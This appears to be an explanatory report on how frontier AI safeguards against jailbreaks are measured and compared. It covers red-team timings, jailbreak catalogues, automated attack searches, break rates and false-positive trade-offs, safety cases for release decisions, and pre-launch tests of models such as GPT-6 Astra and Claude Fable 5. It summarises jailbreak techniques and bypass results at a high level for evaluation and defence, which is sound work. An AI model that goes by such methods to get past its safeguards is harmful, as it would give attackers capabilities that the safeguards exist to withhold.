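Developers also compare their models' safeguards. Anthropic, for example, claimed that Fable 5's were stronger than those of its earlier models. A clean testing record alone can't support such a claim, because two models can go unbroken through the same hours of testing and still differ widely in how hard they are to break. Testers can compare models by timing how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, replaying a collection of known attacks, or running the same search for new attacks on every model. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge how such safeguards compare across models.

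### Timing the testers

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long an expert red-teamer took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The expert took 10 minutes on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. On the older model, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public, while the newer model required a complex new attack. The two attacks were similarly effective, succeeding on 98% and 89% of harmful requests, respectively.

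The switch from a public method to a new one is good evidence that safeguards improved, but the figure of 40 is much less certain, because the institute gives only one time for each model and luck plays a large part in any search. The 3/*T* limit assumes that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate. Under the same assumption, if two models are equally hard to break, with rate *r*, and the first takes time *T*₁, the chance that the second takes more than *x* times as long is e^(−*rxT*₁) averaged over the possible values of *T*₁, which is 1/(1 + *x*). For *x* = 39, the chance is 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

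A single pair of timings can therefore easily differ from the true ratio by a factor of up to 39 in either direction. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so the 95% interval for the true ratio runs

from 42 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.1 to 42 × 39 ≈ 1,600.

Based on the timings alone, the newer model might be barely harder to break than the older one, or more than a thousand times harder. If the institute had timed five independent searches on each model and the averages had differed by the same factor, the interval would have narrowed to about 11 to 156 times harder.

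Assuming a constant rate probably exaggerates the uncertainty here. It implies that a search averaging 10 minutes would often take as little as half a minute or as much as half an hour, but an expert exploiting a known weakness probably needs about the same time every time. Finding a new attack depends more on luck. The evidence supports the claim that one model is much harder to break than the other, but not a claim that it is harder by any particular multiple.

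Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) and says his team is working on better ones. He reports that attacks on the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Across recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

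By the same calculation, the interval for the five-hour and 10-minute timings runs from about 0.8 to 1,200, so those two timings alone can't rule out equal difficulty. But the AI Security Institute reports that it has often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology. Companies build some classifiers to catch only one category of misuse, which leaves the others with less protection and plausibly explains the difference.

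This unevenness explains how a system card can describe hours of failed attacks while people on social media break the same model in an afternoon. It is also why jailbreak times from different domains shouldn't be ranked together. UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in 2026 was for cyberattacks, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5's safeguards were slightly weaker than those of the model that took seven hours to jailbreak on biology.

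The attacks change as well. Davies says his team comes up with more sophisticated ones whenever defenders make progress. If safeguards and attack methods improve at the same pace, the time to jailbreak stays constant, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the safeguards haven't improved. Testers could separate the two effects by attacking an older model again with their newest tools. Without that check, attack time is still a useful measure of how long a skilled attacker would need at a particular date, but it depends on both the safeguards and the attack methods.

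A more capable model does not necessarily have better safeguards. The AI Security Institute compared models' robustness to attacks from a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Those scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes differences in safeguards mainly to how much effort companies put into them.

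### Replaying known attacks

Testing every model with the same attacks keeps the comparison from depending on how lucky testers were in finding attacks for each one. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tries them on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

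Such a large drop suggests progress, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Hall doesn't say how large the catalogue is or what each jailbreak unlocked. If 0DIN added entries between releases, the models faced different tests. Hall also writes both that 0DIN completed its run on Fable 5 before Anthropic suspended the model and that the suspension cut testing short, making 11 a minimum. If 0DIN had tried only part of the catalogue by then, some of the drop from 91 to 11 came from the missing tests.

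Catalogues also favour new models because a jailbreak usually enters a catalogue after it has worked on an existing model. Suppose two equally strong models are each vulnerable to an independent random tenth of all possible attacks, and researchers catalogue every attack that works on the first. When they replay the catalogue, every attack succeeds on the first model but only about a tenth succeed on the second, which looks ten times stronger. Models from the same developer share many weaknesses, so the real effect is smaller, but it still inflates the apparent improvement.

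Developers can also train their models and classifiers against published attacks, but this training may not stop reworded versions. A low score therefore partly measures how thoroughly the developer collected old attacks. Collecting them offers some protection, since many would-be criminals will copy a method without improving it, but the score shows little about how well the safeguards would stop attackers who can invent their own.

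0DIN has a commercial interest in this way of measuring safeguards. It sells a scanner that tests AI systems against known attacks, and Hall's article advertises the scanner and invites readers to request a trial. This gives 0DIN a reason to present its catalogue as the best measure of resilience. It doesn't make the counts wrong, and the article does credit Anthropic with progress.

The industry consortium MLCommons has a more formal version of the method. Its benchmark grades a system first without jailbreaks and then with publicly known ones, and reports the difference as the Resilience Gap. The gap can mislead without the starting score. A system that answers 40% of harmful requests when asked plainly and 45% under attack has a gap of five points. One that goes from 1% to 11% has a gap of ten points, although it is far safer in both conditions.

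Scores can also shift between editions of the same ranking. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 on its July security index, where higher is better. In August, it gave the same model 70.28 and its successor, Grok 4.5, 45.20. The August scores suggest that xAI's safeguards became much weaker between the two models, but comparing Grok 4.5's August score with Grok 4.3's July score suggests the opposite. Whatever caused the jump, only scores from the same edition can support a comparison.

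### Running the same search on every model

FAR.AI tries to avoid the weaknesses of a fixed catalogue by assembling new attacks from known techniques and testing the same ones on every model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe 67 building blocks, including role-play, disguised text and scripted follow-up messages. They adapted most of these from public sources because they expected developers to have already blocked the published versions.

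The blocks fit together in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work. The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on a small sample of requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set. To count as universal, an attack had to pass FAR.AI's three-quarters rule in at least one domain.

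In July 2026 this search produced very different results for four leading models:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | FAR.AI's cost estimate for finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

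The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, but none of the same attacks were universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Small differences in test conditions don't explain the gap either. Timm and colleagues ran the first screening of the two stronger models at a medium reasoning setting and the others at high. Models generally resist jailbreaks better when they reason more, so this difference put the two stronger models at a disadvantage.

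### What the cost figures mean

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost is the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. FAR.AI's announcement describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. Timm and colleagues define the figure as the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, which is a weaker claim. The expert-guided search found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost at $24 in cybersecurity, Grok 4.5's weakest domain.

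The figure for the two unbroken models needs more care. Timm and colleagues call it a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists. If FAR.AI had simply spent $14,200 on a search that found nothing, the 3/*T* calculation would apply with dollars in place of hours, and the 95% lower limit on the average cost would be

$14,200 ÷ ln 20 ≈ $4,700.

To establish $14,200 as a 95% lower limit in this way, testers would need to spend about $42,500 without finding anything. Even at $4,700, the cost would be about 80 times the figure for Grok 4.5, so the choice of method changes the size of the gap but not the ranking.

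Dollar costs also depend on what developers charge. If one developer charges twice as much per request as another, the same search costs more, even though the safeguards are no better. Counting attacks avoids this problem. If 1,000 random attacks from FAR.AI's pool include no universal jailbreak, then, with 95% confidence, no more than about 0.3% of the pool's combinations would pass FAR.AI's test for one. The pool is so large that 0.3% would still be about 300,000 working attacks.

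### Limits of an equal search

FAR.AI's search can't rank models for which it finds no universal jailbreaks. It found none for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so it provides no evidence that Fable 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8, even though 0DIN's counts for those two models differed greatly.

UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and of GPT-5.6 in every round before its launch. Its expert testers could adapt to the safeguards, while Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers. Those attacks, which include UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, can be much stronger, but running them against every model would have cost far more. The leaderboard therefore measures resistance to cheap attacks prepared in advance. A model that does badly on it has a serious problem, though a skilled attacker may still jailbreak even a high-scoring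 model within hours.

Grading errors also affect the counts. FAR.AI used a language model to score each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content. When its red-teamers checked a sample of 600 answers, the automated grader had wrongly labelled 2.3% of the harmless or unhelpful answers as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the grader misses jailbreaks at random, an attack that works on 90% of requests will appear to work on about 69% and fail the 75% test.

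The grader missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If its errors were random, even a perfect attack would score only 67% in biology. The errors can't be completely random, because Timm and colleagues recorded 10 universal biological jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3. Still, a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence than the same count in cybersecurity.

These errors matter less when comparing the weaker models, because the grader missed similar shares of real jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI had many fewer successful attacks on Claude and GPT models to check the grader against. If those models' jailbroken answers tend to be shorter or more guarded, the grader may miss more of them.

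FAR.AI has ties to the companies it ranks, since it also tests unreleased models for many frontier developers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge. The automated scoring leaves little room for favouritism, but a developer that has already fixed weaknesses FAR.AI found may do better on FAR.AI's public test than against unfamiliar testers.

### Break rates in Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, covers newer models. Its one-attempt break rates for chemical and biological misuse come from both single messages and longer conversations. Gray Swan tested 54 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a break rate of 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse, and Gemini 4 Neon, which had rates of 5.7% and 6.2%.

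A break rate distinguishes models more finely than FAR.AI's count, because it can fall between 0% and 100% even if no single attack is universal. But a large difference in the rate per attempt may matter little to someone who keeps trying. If attempts succeed independently at the chemical rates, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed about half the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. With 200 attempts, the figure for Astra rises to about 94%.

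Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests may never get through, while an attacker who learns from failures may succeed sooner than calculated. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. Two models with similar rates on the first attempt could therefore differ greatly by the fiftieth.

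Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, and it draws its attacks from public contests. Participants don't know which model they are attacking, so a model's reputation can't influence how hard they try. In a November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight Nvidia model that anyone can download and run.

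Gray Swan also has customers among the companies it ranks. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last in the November contest. That result is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't rule out pressure from a larger customer.

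### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison uses the same requests, access, tester skill, effort and grading for each model, and tests the same parts of each system. The requests should match even within one category, because the AI Security Institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak while refusing others on the same subject. If testers use different requests for each model, differences in the results may come from the requests rather than the safeguards.

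Comparisons can penalise a developer for giving testers deeper access, because a competitor that offers only the public interface may appear more robust. Testers can correct for this by first attacking both models through the public interface, then reporting separately what they found with deeper access.

The testers' skill and methods can greatly change the result. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack defended models in multi-turn conversations. The attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated, single-message attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. A ranking based only on the automated attacks would have missed most of the weakness. On the two models that FAR.AI broke, the expert found far more universal jailbreaks in 500 attacks than the random search did in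 1,000.

Real attackers adapt to their target, so using the same attacks on every model doesn't test each one equally hard. A stronger design would give several teams of similar skill the same number of hours on each model and let them adapt their attacks. The teams should attack the models in different orders, because what they learn from one will help them with the next. This would cost much more than replaying prompts, but it would show how much the results vary between teams, which a single timing can't show.

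Graders need to apply the same standard to every model, including models tested at different times. As Tom's Hardware points out, the baseline for the Frontier Model Forum's draft severity ratings changes as models evolve, so falling ratings wouldn't prove that safeguards had improved.

Testers must also decide whether they are comparing models or complete products. Timm and colleagues sent their attacks through developers' programming interfaces, where classifiers can operate alongside the model's refusals. A chat product may have further safeguards, such as account bans. The Fable 5 product can also pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8, an older model. If Opus 4.8 then gives a harmful answer, the product has failed, although Fable 5 didn't write the answer. Testers comparing models should record which one answered, while those comparing products should count the failure either way.

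### Robustness and false positives

Comparisons of robustness need to include false positives, the harmless requests that the safeguards block, because a system that blocks every request can't be jailbroken but is useless. FAR.AI's 360 requests are all harmful, so its ranking can't show how much usefulness each developer gave up for its result.

Suppose testers send two systems the same 1,000 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 harmless requests. System A blocks 990 of the attempts and 100 of the harmless requests, while system B blocks 950 attempts and 5 harmless requests. A therefore lets through a fifth as many attempts as B, but B's developer could lower the score at which its classifier blocks a request. If B then blocked 995 attempts and 100 harmless requests, its classifier would be better than A's, and A's original lead would have come from a stricter setting.

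A researcher comparing classifiers should adjust them to the same false positive rate, but one comparing products should keep the developers' settings, because those are what attackers and customers face. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a developer shouldn't use a stricter setting as evidence of a better classifier.

The number of harmless requests a stricter setting blocks depends on how many people make them. If a million ordinary requests arrive for every 100 jailbreak attempts, system A's original setting stops about four more attacks than B's and blocks about 95,000 more harmless requests. That might be worthwhile if any of the four attacks could help someone build a biological weapon, but it is harder to justify if they concern routine hacking and many of the blocked users are repairing their own software. The AI Security Institute suggests that misuse categories with few harmless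 applications may be easier to defend for this reason. A better result in biology than in cybersecurity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the developer built a better classifier.

Scale AI's *Fortress* tests for both problems by pairing dangerous prompts with harmless ones. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, publishes a risk score for answering harmfully and an over-refusal score for refusing harmless requests, but it ranks models by the risk score alone and puts the over-refusal score in parentheses. A model that refused every prompt would therefore rank first, despite having the worst possible over-refusal score.

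False positive rates also depend on which harmless requests testers choose. Questions about vaccines or software repairs resemble forbidden requests more closely than questions about cooking, so safeguards will block more of them. A developer's figure for all its traffic, such as Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions, can't be compared with a score from a test of difficult cases. Anthropic's figure also counts sessions, while many tests count individual requests.

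The trade-off also complicates comparisons between versions of the same product. Fable 5's wider safety margin may explain part of the fall in 0DIN's counts. Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifiers, and testers would have to repeat the same biological attacks on both versions to find out whether that made the model easier to misuse.

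## From test results to a release decision

Even the model that is hardest to jailbreak may be too dangerous to release, and a less robust one may be safe enough, depending on how much damage successful attackers could do with each. A developer therefore has to estimate how much harm the remaining jailbreaks would cause and compare that with the most it is willing to accept. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), which has three authors from UK AISI, works through this reasoning for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

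### The misuse safety case

The attackers in the example have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has already found that the model would help them without safeguards. Experts then write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer has got answered after a given time, with partial credit for partly useful answers. This produces a curve for each red-teamer, which is more informative than recording only whether the model was jailbroken.

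Bans would keep interrupting this work, so the testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds time to a tester's total whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to get new accounts despite identity checks. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

The developer next converts effort into expected harm. Suppose attackers make *a* attempts a year, a successful attempt does damage *D*, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The expected harm per year is

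*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards lower *R* by making attackers slower. If an attacker makes *Q* requests per hour and needs *E*(*r*) extra hours to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

*p*(guarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) equals *p*(unguarded) at time *r*/*Q*.

For example, if an attacker needs 100 hours to reach a given chance of success with an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards takes another 60 hours, the attacker needs 160 hours to reach the same chance with the guarded model. Some attackers will have given up by then. The developer takes the harm it expects if it releases the guarded model, subtracts the harm it would expect if it released no model, and compares the difference with its threshold.

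Every step depends on premises that a red-team result can't establish alone:

| Step | Premise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| From testing to attackers' effort | The requests are representative, the released safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones, and testers are at least as capable and motivated as attackers | Expert review of the requests; a comparison of the two systems; testers' credentials, access and pay |
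| From effort to chance of success | Safeguards affect attackers only by costing them time, and the estimate doesn't overstate that cost | Capability tests; a separate test of bans |
| From chance of success to expected harm | The developer hasn't underestimated the number of attempts or the damage, or overlooked another route to harm | Surveys of experts on the threat; capability tests |
| From expected harm to release | Harm stays below the threshold even while the developer repairs a new jailbreak | A numerical threshold; continued testing; a repair deadline the developer can meet |

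To support the premise about testers, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them large sums for success and give them no shares in the company. They also suggest that the developer avoid training the safeguards on these testers' attacks, except through the same routine patching that the released product gets.

The premises about attackers are much harder to support because the evidence is mostly expert judgment. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and say that some of its assumptions are false. They recommend choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution at every step would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

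### A small example

Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 333 hours, the highest rate that 1,000 hours of clean testing would leave plausible. An attacker who searches for 50 hours then succeeds with a probability of

1 − e^(−50/333) ≈ 14%.

If the developer bans him after five hours and he can't return, the probability falls to

1 − e^(−5/333) ≈ 1.5%.

Most of that benefit depends on keeping him out. If he can get a new account with ten hours' work, he can spend 20 of his 50 hours searching, and his chance is about 6%.

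To estimate the expected harm from these chances, suppose that 20 attackers try each year and that each successful attack causes $1 billion in harm. Each attacker has a 0.1% chance of success without the AI model and a 2% chance with full use of it. The developer's threshold is $10 million of added expected harm per year. These figures are invented, and the example simplifies the published model by giving each attacker either full use of the AI model or none.

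| Safeguards | Chance that an attacker gets full use of the model | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $380 million |
| Safeguards without bans | 14% | $53 million |
| Bans after 5 hours; a new account takes 10 hours | 6% | $22 million |
| Bans after 5 hours; no return | 1.5% | $5.7 million |

Only the last set of safeguards passes. The red team's result is the same in the last three rows, so the release decision depends entirely on how well the bans work. Testers often work with bans switched off, as they did with OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, and their results then provide no direct evidence of how well the bans work.

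### How one shared jailbreak changes the result

The example assumes that every attacker has to find his own jailbreak, but one attacker can post a working method online for all the others to use. If 20 attackers search for five hours each, they spend 100 hours in total and have about a 26% chance that at least one of them succeeds.

Most people who look for jailbreaks aren't planning an attack, but they can publish what they find. If 1,000 hobbyists spend five hours each and are only a tenth as effective as the testers, their work equals 500 hours of expert searching. The chance that somebody finds a universal jailbreak is then about 78%, even though the developer bans each hobbyist after five hours. Bans also do less to stop someone who starts with a working jailbreak, because they can skip the failed attempts that would expose them.

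While the shared jailbreak works, added harm returns to the rate without safeguards, $380 million a year or about $1 million a day. The developer has already used $5.7 million of its $10 million annual allowance, so about four such days would use up the rest. Those days begin when attackers start using the jailbreak, which may be long before the developer hears of it. The developer therefore needs to look for successful misuse in its own traffic and for jailbreaks on public forums, and to fix them quickly. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

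The four-day limit assumes that harm follows as soon as an attacker has access. If an attack takes months, the developer has longer to react. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that appears after release and makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still had to carry out the rest of the attack. A developer that repaired the safeguards or restricted access within a month would have acted in time.

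They chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open problem. This limits how well the argument applies to cybersecurity, where an attacker may be able to use a working exploit within days of obtaining it.

### What the developers' frameworks require

A safety case needs a threshold, which would naturally come from the developer's safety framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe"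 or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard and a young field. They also measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. But without a measurable limit, outsiders can't carry out the last step of the safety case, even with all the test results.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels, which call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. The company activated its level 3 protections for a new model in May 2025. In the version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail a role resembling an executive in charge of risk. This gives it an advantage over its competitors, but such an executive still works for the developer.

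OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the safeguards the company expects to need and how it will confirm internally, and show externally, that they are sufficient. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for meeting that standard. The update also introduced Safeguards Reports, which assess how well the protections work and inform the release decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't increase.

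AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that it generally doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. In the worked example, that is like requiring a low chance of success without saying whether 14% or 1.5% is low enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

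Google DeepMind's research paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes closest to the method of Clymer and colleagues. It proposes using safety cases to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability or, once the model has it, that the safeguards keep the risk low. This is a proposed research approach, separate from the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

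OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though UK AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards, so it evidently doesn't treat confirmation by an outside tester as a condition of release. Stelling and colleagues found little independent oversight of any kind across the industry. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps, including a pause in development.

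California law puts some pressure on large developers to follow their own frameworks. It requires them to publish the frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to do whatever is appropriate, a court will rarely be able to tell that it has broken the promise.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

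OpenAI had to apply its standard to Astra, an unusually dangerous model, in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold and that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI released the model two days later.

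The evidence of Astra's capabilities was strong. In a laboratory test, OpenAI gave Astra a web browser's source code and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a version without some of the browser's usual protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, a private security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI took the more cautious view of Astra's abilities.

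The company's published account of the safeguards summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which also contains details that could help attackers. The company planned for much the same catastrophic attacks as it had for GPT-5.6. It also considered attackers who split a task across several accounts or take over a trusted customer's account, as well as harmful actions that Astra might take without being asked.

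OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the product. It also favoured Astra, because OpenAI's attack programs had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attack program it hadn't used in training.

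The four private firms that attacked the whole system reported no qualifying jailbreak. To qualify, an attack had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's rules forbid, and the company then checked how much of its ability the model retained. When OpenAI published the system card, it was still testing countermeasures to the jailbreaks its own searches had found.

UK AISI also examined Astra, but the work reported in the card concerned whether people could monitor the model's reasoning. The institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. The card reports no attempt by the institute to jailbreak Astra, which would have been especially informative given its repeated success against GPT-5.6.

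OpenAI held back Astra's most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. On tasks that required a demonstration exploit, OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Even under Daybreak Blue, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests.

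However, ordinary users have the same underlying model. OpenAI withholds the functions from them with refusals and monitoring, so a good enough jailbreak could give an ordinary user some of the functions that Daybreak Blue gives vetted users. The restriction means fewer people can use these functions openly, but how well it stops attackers still depends on the safeguards.

The company also prepared for jailbreaks that its tests had missed. It runs a response team around the clock and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. A separate monitor checks for unauthorized actions by the model itself and can stop a task. The monitor runs while the model is working, so some harm may occur before it intervenes. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

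OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group used the full, confidential report to make a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary supports the first step of a safety case, since it shows that people and programs tried hard to break the system. It gives no numerical threshold and no estimate of how many hours an attacker would need, how many attackers would try or how much harm would result. The full report may contain some of this, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's conclusion follows from the evidence.

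### Cost, delay and the choice of judge

Like Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't aim for perfect robustness. It expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and tries to ensure that finding them takes considerable time and effort. If OpenAI is right, a rule that allowed no jailbreaks would block the release of every capable model, including those that defenders could use to repair software. In the worked example, effective bans cut expected harm by nearly 90%, even though every jailbreak remained possible.

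Whether a delay is long enough depends on the attacker. At one universal jailbreak per 333 hours, a person working 40 hours a week would need about eight weeks on average, which might discourage a novice. A team of eight equally skilled people would need about one week. OpenAI's scenarios for Astra include well-resourced attackers, who could easily assemble such a team. Against them, the developer has to rely more on detecting the attack and limiting who gets access.

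Critics such as AI Lab Watch and Stelling and colleagues could accept that the goal of safeguards is to make attackers' work harder and slower, and still object that developers decide for themselves when their safeguards do this well enough. A developer earns money from a release and falls behind competitors if it waits. With no agreed pass mark, it can test its safeguards first and then call whatever level they reached sufficient. The common jailbreak rating that OpenAI is developing with other companies wouldn't solve this, because it grades individual jailbreaks and doesn't set a limit on the risk from a release.

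Developers sometimes act against their commercial interest, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. They also know their own systems best, which is a reason to have them write the safety case but doesn't require that they also approve it. An outside reviewer could read the confidential report if the developer had committed beforehand to a threshold, a set of attackers and a repair deadline.

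The reviewer would need to examine the assumptions as closely as the test results, because red-teaming cannot show how many attackers there will be. In the worked example, the developer assumes 20 attackers a year, and the strongest safeguards pass with $5.7 million of added harm. If the developer had assumed 40, the figure would be $11.3 million and the same safeguards would fail.

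## Claude Fable 5: the tests before launch and the suspension after it

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after judging its safeguards robust enough for general use. Three days later it withdrew the model from every customer, because the US government had learned of a way to bypass those safeguards and imposed export controls. Anthropic later confirmed that the method worked, but it and the government disagreed about how much this mattered. The tests Anthropic published at launch are relevant to that disagreement because they had already found similar weaknesses.

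### What the safeguards had to hold back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards keep ordinary customers from using Mythos 5's hacking skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model, without safeguards, had to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. It succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. The test left out some of Firefox's protections, so real attacks would be harder. UK AISI tested early versions of the model without safeguards and judged that it could attack small, poorly secured company networks once it was inside them.

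Anthropic screens cyber requests in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. The probe and classifier together determine whether to block the conversation. On tasks that required attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. They may need evidence from several steps to detect an attack, and a single question provides less evidence.

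Because Opus 4.8 usually answers the blocked requests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds only as long as nobody gets past the safeguards.

### The tests before launch

For the safeguard tests, Anthropic designed realistic attack tasks, such as writing ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. It gave some of these tasks to outside testers, who attacked either Fable 5 or a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

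| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5, launch version of the safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Jailbreak for single questions; some malicious multi-step work; no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
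| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions; hours not given | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack; about five days on another technique | One Firefox exploit; several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Not stated separately | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
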